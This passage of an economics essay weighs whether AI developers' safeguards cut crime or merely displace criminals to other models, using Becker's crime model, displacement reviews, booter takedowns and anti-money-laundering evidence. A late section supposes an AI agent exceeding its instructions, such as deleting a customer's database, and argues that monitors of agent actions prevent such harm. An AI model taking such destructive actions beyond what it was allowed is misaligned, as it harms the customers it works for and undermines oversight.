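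where Y is the takings, c the cost of committing the crime, p the chance of punishment and f the punishment, expressed as the money the offender would pay to avoid it. He commits the crime if the gain exceeds what he could earn otherwise.

Suppose a scammer takes $100,000 a year, spends $20,000 on tools and helpers, and has a 2 percent chance of a punishment he would pay $500,000 to avoid. His expected gain is $70,000. If a developer blocks him and the next-best model adds $15,000 to his costs, he still gains $55,000, which is more than the $30,000 he could earn in a legal job, so he switches models. A scammer with the same costs and risk who takes only $70,000 sees his gain fall from $40,000 to $25,000, so he quits. If eight in ten scammers take $100,000 and the rest take $70,000, victims still lose about 85 percent of what they lost before the block.

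How many criminals switch to a substitute depends on how much worse it is and how profitable their crime is. A safeguard mostly stops people whose schemes were barely profitable, and those schemes cause less harm than average.

Becker also added up costs, much as the break-even comparison does. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) explains that because crime harms society and fighting it uses resources, some amount of crime minimises the total loss. The theory also suggests saving money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely, leaving p × f unchanged. That works badly against online fraud. When the offender lives in a country that won't arrest him, p is close to zero and a longer sentence adds almost no deterrence. People who enjoy risk also respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

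### When police block a crime, does it move?

Criminologists have often tested for displacement, in which crime moves to another place, time, target, method or type of offence, and they usually find little. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for displacement. About 26 percent found signs of it, and 27 percent found the opposite effect, in which crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't cover. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction the measure produced.

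The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any displacement, however small. It doesn't measure what fraction of the blocked crime came back, so it is not an estimate of d. Reviewers counted evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises police, warns readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

The Center's *The Evidence on Displacement* also suggests that displacement is more likely among the offenders who matter here, because career criminals and people who want money are more likely than opportunists to find another target. But offenders tend to stay with places and methods they know, so they are less likely to move to distant places or unfamiliar methods. The guide cites new identification rules in Sweden, which sharply reduced cheque fraud without any sign of a rise in other crimes. It also notes that studies can miss displacement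 into crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn it first, while a scammer blocked by one chatbot can paste the same prompt into another within a minute. Switching to an open-weight model is harder, because setting one up on rented machines takes knowledge that many criminals lack. Even so, the review's findings are probably too optimistic when applied to ordinary fraud.

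### Services that sell online attacks

Police action against "booters" is a closer match. For a few tens of dollars a month, these websites let anyone flood a chosen target with traffic until it stops working. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied five years of attacks, using the attack counts that booters publish and a network of decoy servers that imitated the machines attackers use to bounce traffic at their victims.

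When police took down a single booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, attacks fell only briefly. A broader FBI operation in December 2018 combined takedowns with arrests and cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Closing a forum section where booters advertised also had a lasting effect. Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who run the servers, because the work takes some technical skill but is tedious and carries little status.

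This evidence is better suited to estimating displacement than most because it covers attacks across the whole market. If a customer moved from a closed booter to an open one, his attacks stayed in the total, so the fall already accounts for such moves. But the decoys detect only one kind of attack, so customers who switched to another kind would appear to have stopped.

Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks removes about 6 percent of a year's total, so police would have to repeat such operations to make a lasting difference, and they have. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used web traffic, millions of attack records and chats among users to examine a later global operation. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the same research team concluded that police probably can't eliminate booters and should instead keep pushing them back. The team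 would count it as a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and served only committed criminals. AI safeguards may well have a similar effect, driving off casual users first and leaving the professionals.

Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, differ from AI models in what police can seize. A booter is a criminal business with a website and staff, while a general-purpose AI model is a lawful product with mostly lawful customers. Nobody can seize an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. The closest equivalents to booters are sellers of stolen AI accounts, and the evidence supports going after them more than it supports restricting the models.

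### Money-laundering controls

Money laundering means passing criminal income through businesses so that it looks legitimate. To help catch it, banks have to check who their customers are, watch transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Like AI developers that monitor their users, banks screen everyone to find a few criminals and pay for the screening themselves.

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, judged the policy by comparing its cost with the criminal money it recovers. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for each dollar recovered. Pol warned that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive.

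Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, estimated a similar ratio by combining data from EU countries into a hypothetical country of 10 million people. Anti-money-laundering controls there cost about €44 million a year, half of which fell on private firms, and led to the confiscation of about €0.47 million that would not otherwise have been recovered. Ferwerda could not quantify the main benefits, such as less crime, and several cost figures rest on one country's data.

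The main objection to Pol's measure is that recovered money is a poor measure of how much laundering is prevented. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, point out that a system that deterred nearly all laundering would also seize very little. They also say American investigators use the banks' reports extensively. In more than 83 percent of the criminal cases that the tax authority's investigators recommended for prosecution over three years, the main suspect had a related filing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since banks must also file a report on any cash transaction above $10,000, and a filing may not have led to the case. Judge and Kashyap think the system falls far short of what it could achieve.

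Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the controls also work by making crime more expensive. Records from six Dutch police cases showed that smuggling drug money to Colombia as cash cost 10 to 15 percent of its value, compared with roughly 0.5 percent for a bank transfer. In Becker's terms, the controls raise c, which should drive out marginal traffickers, as the $15,000 did in the scammer example. However, the evidence covers only six operations, and part of the extra cost goes to other criminals.

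If deterrence were large, crime should fall where controls tighten. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) tested this in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, using the schedule of country assessments by the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that reviews each country's controls. The Task Force sets the order years ahead, so they could compare countries under assessment with countries waiting their turn. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change over four years. Trade with other countries fell by 3.7 percent, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. Fracassi and colleagues caution that crime data are noisy and that better detection could hide a fall in crime. Their result doesn't prove Pol right, but it also doesn't show the deterrence that his critics rely on.

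Money laundering also moves elsewhere when regulation tightens. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) found in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* that business activity rose in US counties with financial links to Caribbean havens after those havens tightened their rules. They attribute the rise to new front companies.

Rules against money laundering also impose costs on lawful businesses. *Weight of Compliance* (2026) reports that stricter American enforcement burdened small banks in areas with a lot of drug trafficking the most. In Colombia, according to *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, an anti-laundering rule reduced deposits at banks in trafficking areas. Those banks then lent less to small firms elsewhere, and the firms' investment, sales and employment fell.

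Pol's ratio doesn't carry over to AI directly. Supervising a chatbot recovers no money, so its ratio would look infinitely bad even if it prevented a great deal of crime. Checking may also be far cheaper for AI, since Anthropic estimates that its classifiers add roughly 1 percent to serving costs, while much of the banks' spending goes on staff. However, displacement could be higher for AI than for laundering. Nearly every country has laundering rules, and large sums are hard to use without a bank somewhere, but a criminal with an open-weight model may not need a supervised firm. The number of accounts a developer bans, like the amount of laundered money seized, can rise while crime stays the same, so it doesn't show whether supervision is reducing crime.

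### Who should pay when offenders can't

No one can bill the criminals, so honest parties have to pay. The cheapest-avoider principle, which assigns the cost to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, still helps decide which of them should. But a measure that only moves criminals to a rival's model prevents little harm, so the public has more reason to pay for measures that work whichever model a criminal uses. Developers and their customers should pay for monitoring their own models, since they would want some of that monitoring anyway.

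**Vetted access for defenders.** Suppose vetting costs $200 a person, and 50,000 defenders would each use a restricted security model to prevent $5,000 of harm to others. Vetting them would cost $10 million and prevent $250 million of harm. A bank will readily pay $200 for each of its security staff, but a volunteer who maintains free software earns nothing from that work to cover the fee. Developers or governments should pay for volunteers and keep the paperwork light for small organisations.

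**Identity checks at cloud and payment firms.** Large open-weight models usually run on rented machines, so identity checks at cloud companies make them a more expensive substitute for criminals. In the example, cutting displacement from 80 to 60 percent would double the harm that supervision prevents, from $300 million to $600 million. Checks that did this would be worth up to $300 million a year to the public, though a single cloud company would see little of that gain. Payment firms already know who many of their customers are, and sharing their checks would save money. At the earlier figures of $10 million in fees and $17 million in lost time, one shared check of 10 million users would cost $27 million, compared with $135 million if five developers each checked the same users.

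Weakly supervised firms would undermine shared identity checks. American banks face close inspection, but Judge and Kashyap report that oversight of smaller money-transfer businesses is far from effective, and that money tends to leave banks as scrutiny grows. Criminals would similarly move to hosting companies with lax checks. Shared checks also put more personal data in one place and exclude people without documents. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective controls, civil liberties and access to financial services, and identity checks for AI would face the same conflict.

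Arrests raise the risk of punishment whatever method a criminal uses, and fixing the security flaws in a hospital's computer helps protect it whichever AI model thieves use. Policing that cut the $3 billion of harm by 5 percent would prevent $150 million. If 80 percent of the harm a developer blocked happened anyway by other means, the developer would have to block 25 percent of the total to prevent as much. It makes sense for taxpayers to fund policing and defence because everyone benefits and no company can charge for the service. Police can do little about offenders in countries that won't cooperate, so the case for spending on defence is stronger than the case for spending on arrests.

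Compensation keeps victims from bearing the loss, though it doesn't prevent the harm. The industry could afford it, since the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 equals about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in 2026. A levy on all developers would pay victims even when nobody can identify the model used, but it would give no single developer a reason to be careful. It also could not reach a foreign developer that gives its model away.

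Making each developer liable for crimes committed with its own model would give it such a reason, but would push it too far toward restriction. A developer's liability falls when criminals move to a rival's model, while the victims' losses don't. Suppose the harm in the example were $6 billion, and the developer had to pay for the part that passed through its model as well as the costs of its policy. It would pay $3.19 billion under supervision and $2.92 billion under restriction, so it would restrict. Including the crime that moves elsewhere, the total cost would be $5.59 billion under supervision and $6.28 billion under restriction, so the developer's choice would cost everyone together $690 million more.

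### Misbehaviour isn't displaced

When a model exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer, the customer has no reason to seek the same harm from another developer's model. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting the customer's database, for example, that harm is prevented. Supervision for misbehaviour therefore displaces almost no harm to other developers, except when customers switch to unsupervised models because they dislike the checks.

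Supervision can be justified even if every blocked criminal comes back, because monitors can also prevent harm from misbehaviour by the AI itself. Suppose the same class of use also causes $500 million a year of such harm and the monitors prevent half of it. The $250 million saved exceeds the whole $190 million cost of supervision. This argument applies only to monitors that check what agents do, because filters for questions about weapons or hacking would catch little misbehaviour.

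### When restriction is worth it for a time

Restricting deployment prevents the most harm while criminals have no comparable model to switch to. That period lasts until open-weight models catch up, which takes roughly three to eight months according to recent estimates.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the uses, worth $400 million, caused $2 billion of the harm. Restricting that tenth costs $93 million a year more than supervising it ($112 million compared with $19 million) but blocks $400 million more harm a year before displacement. The extra cost is worth paying as long as displacement is below about 77 percent. If displacement is 20 percent during a six-month lead, restriction comes out about $114 million ahead of supervision. If it then rises to 90 percent, keeping the restriction loses $53 million a year compared with supervision.

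The gain is smaller if honest users also lack substitutes during the lead. If other models replaced only 30 percent of the value those users lost, the gain from a six-month lead would fall to about $72 million. Defenders can increase the gain by using vetted access to repair flaws during the lead, since the repairs last after criminals catch up. A developer should therefore set a date to review the restriction, and decide whether to keep it based on what open-weight models can do by then.

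Displacement can stay low for longer when misuse requires scarce expertise. Booter customers pay for attacks because they lack the skill to carry them out, and a model that guides a novice through breaking into a company supplies the same kind of missing skill. Without it, the novice has to hire someone, learn the work or give up. Restricting a model that supplies rare skills in hacking or biology can therefore prevent harm even when weaker models are free, but restricting one because it translates scam messages well would achieve almost nothing, since any scammer can get translation elsewhere.
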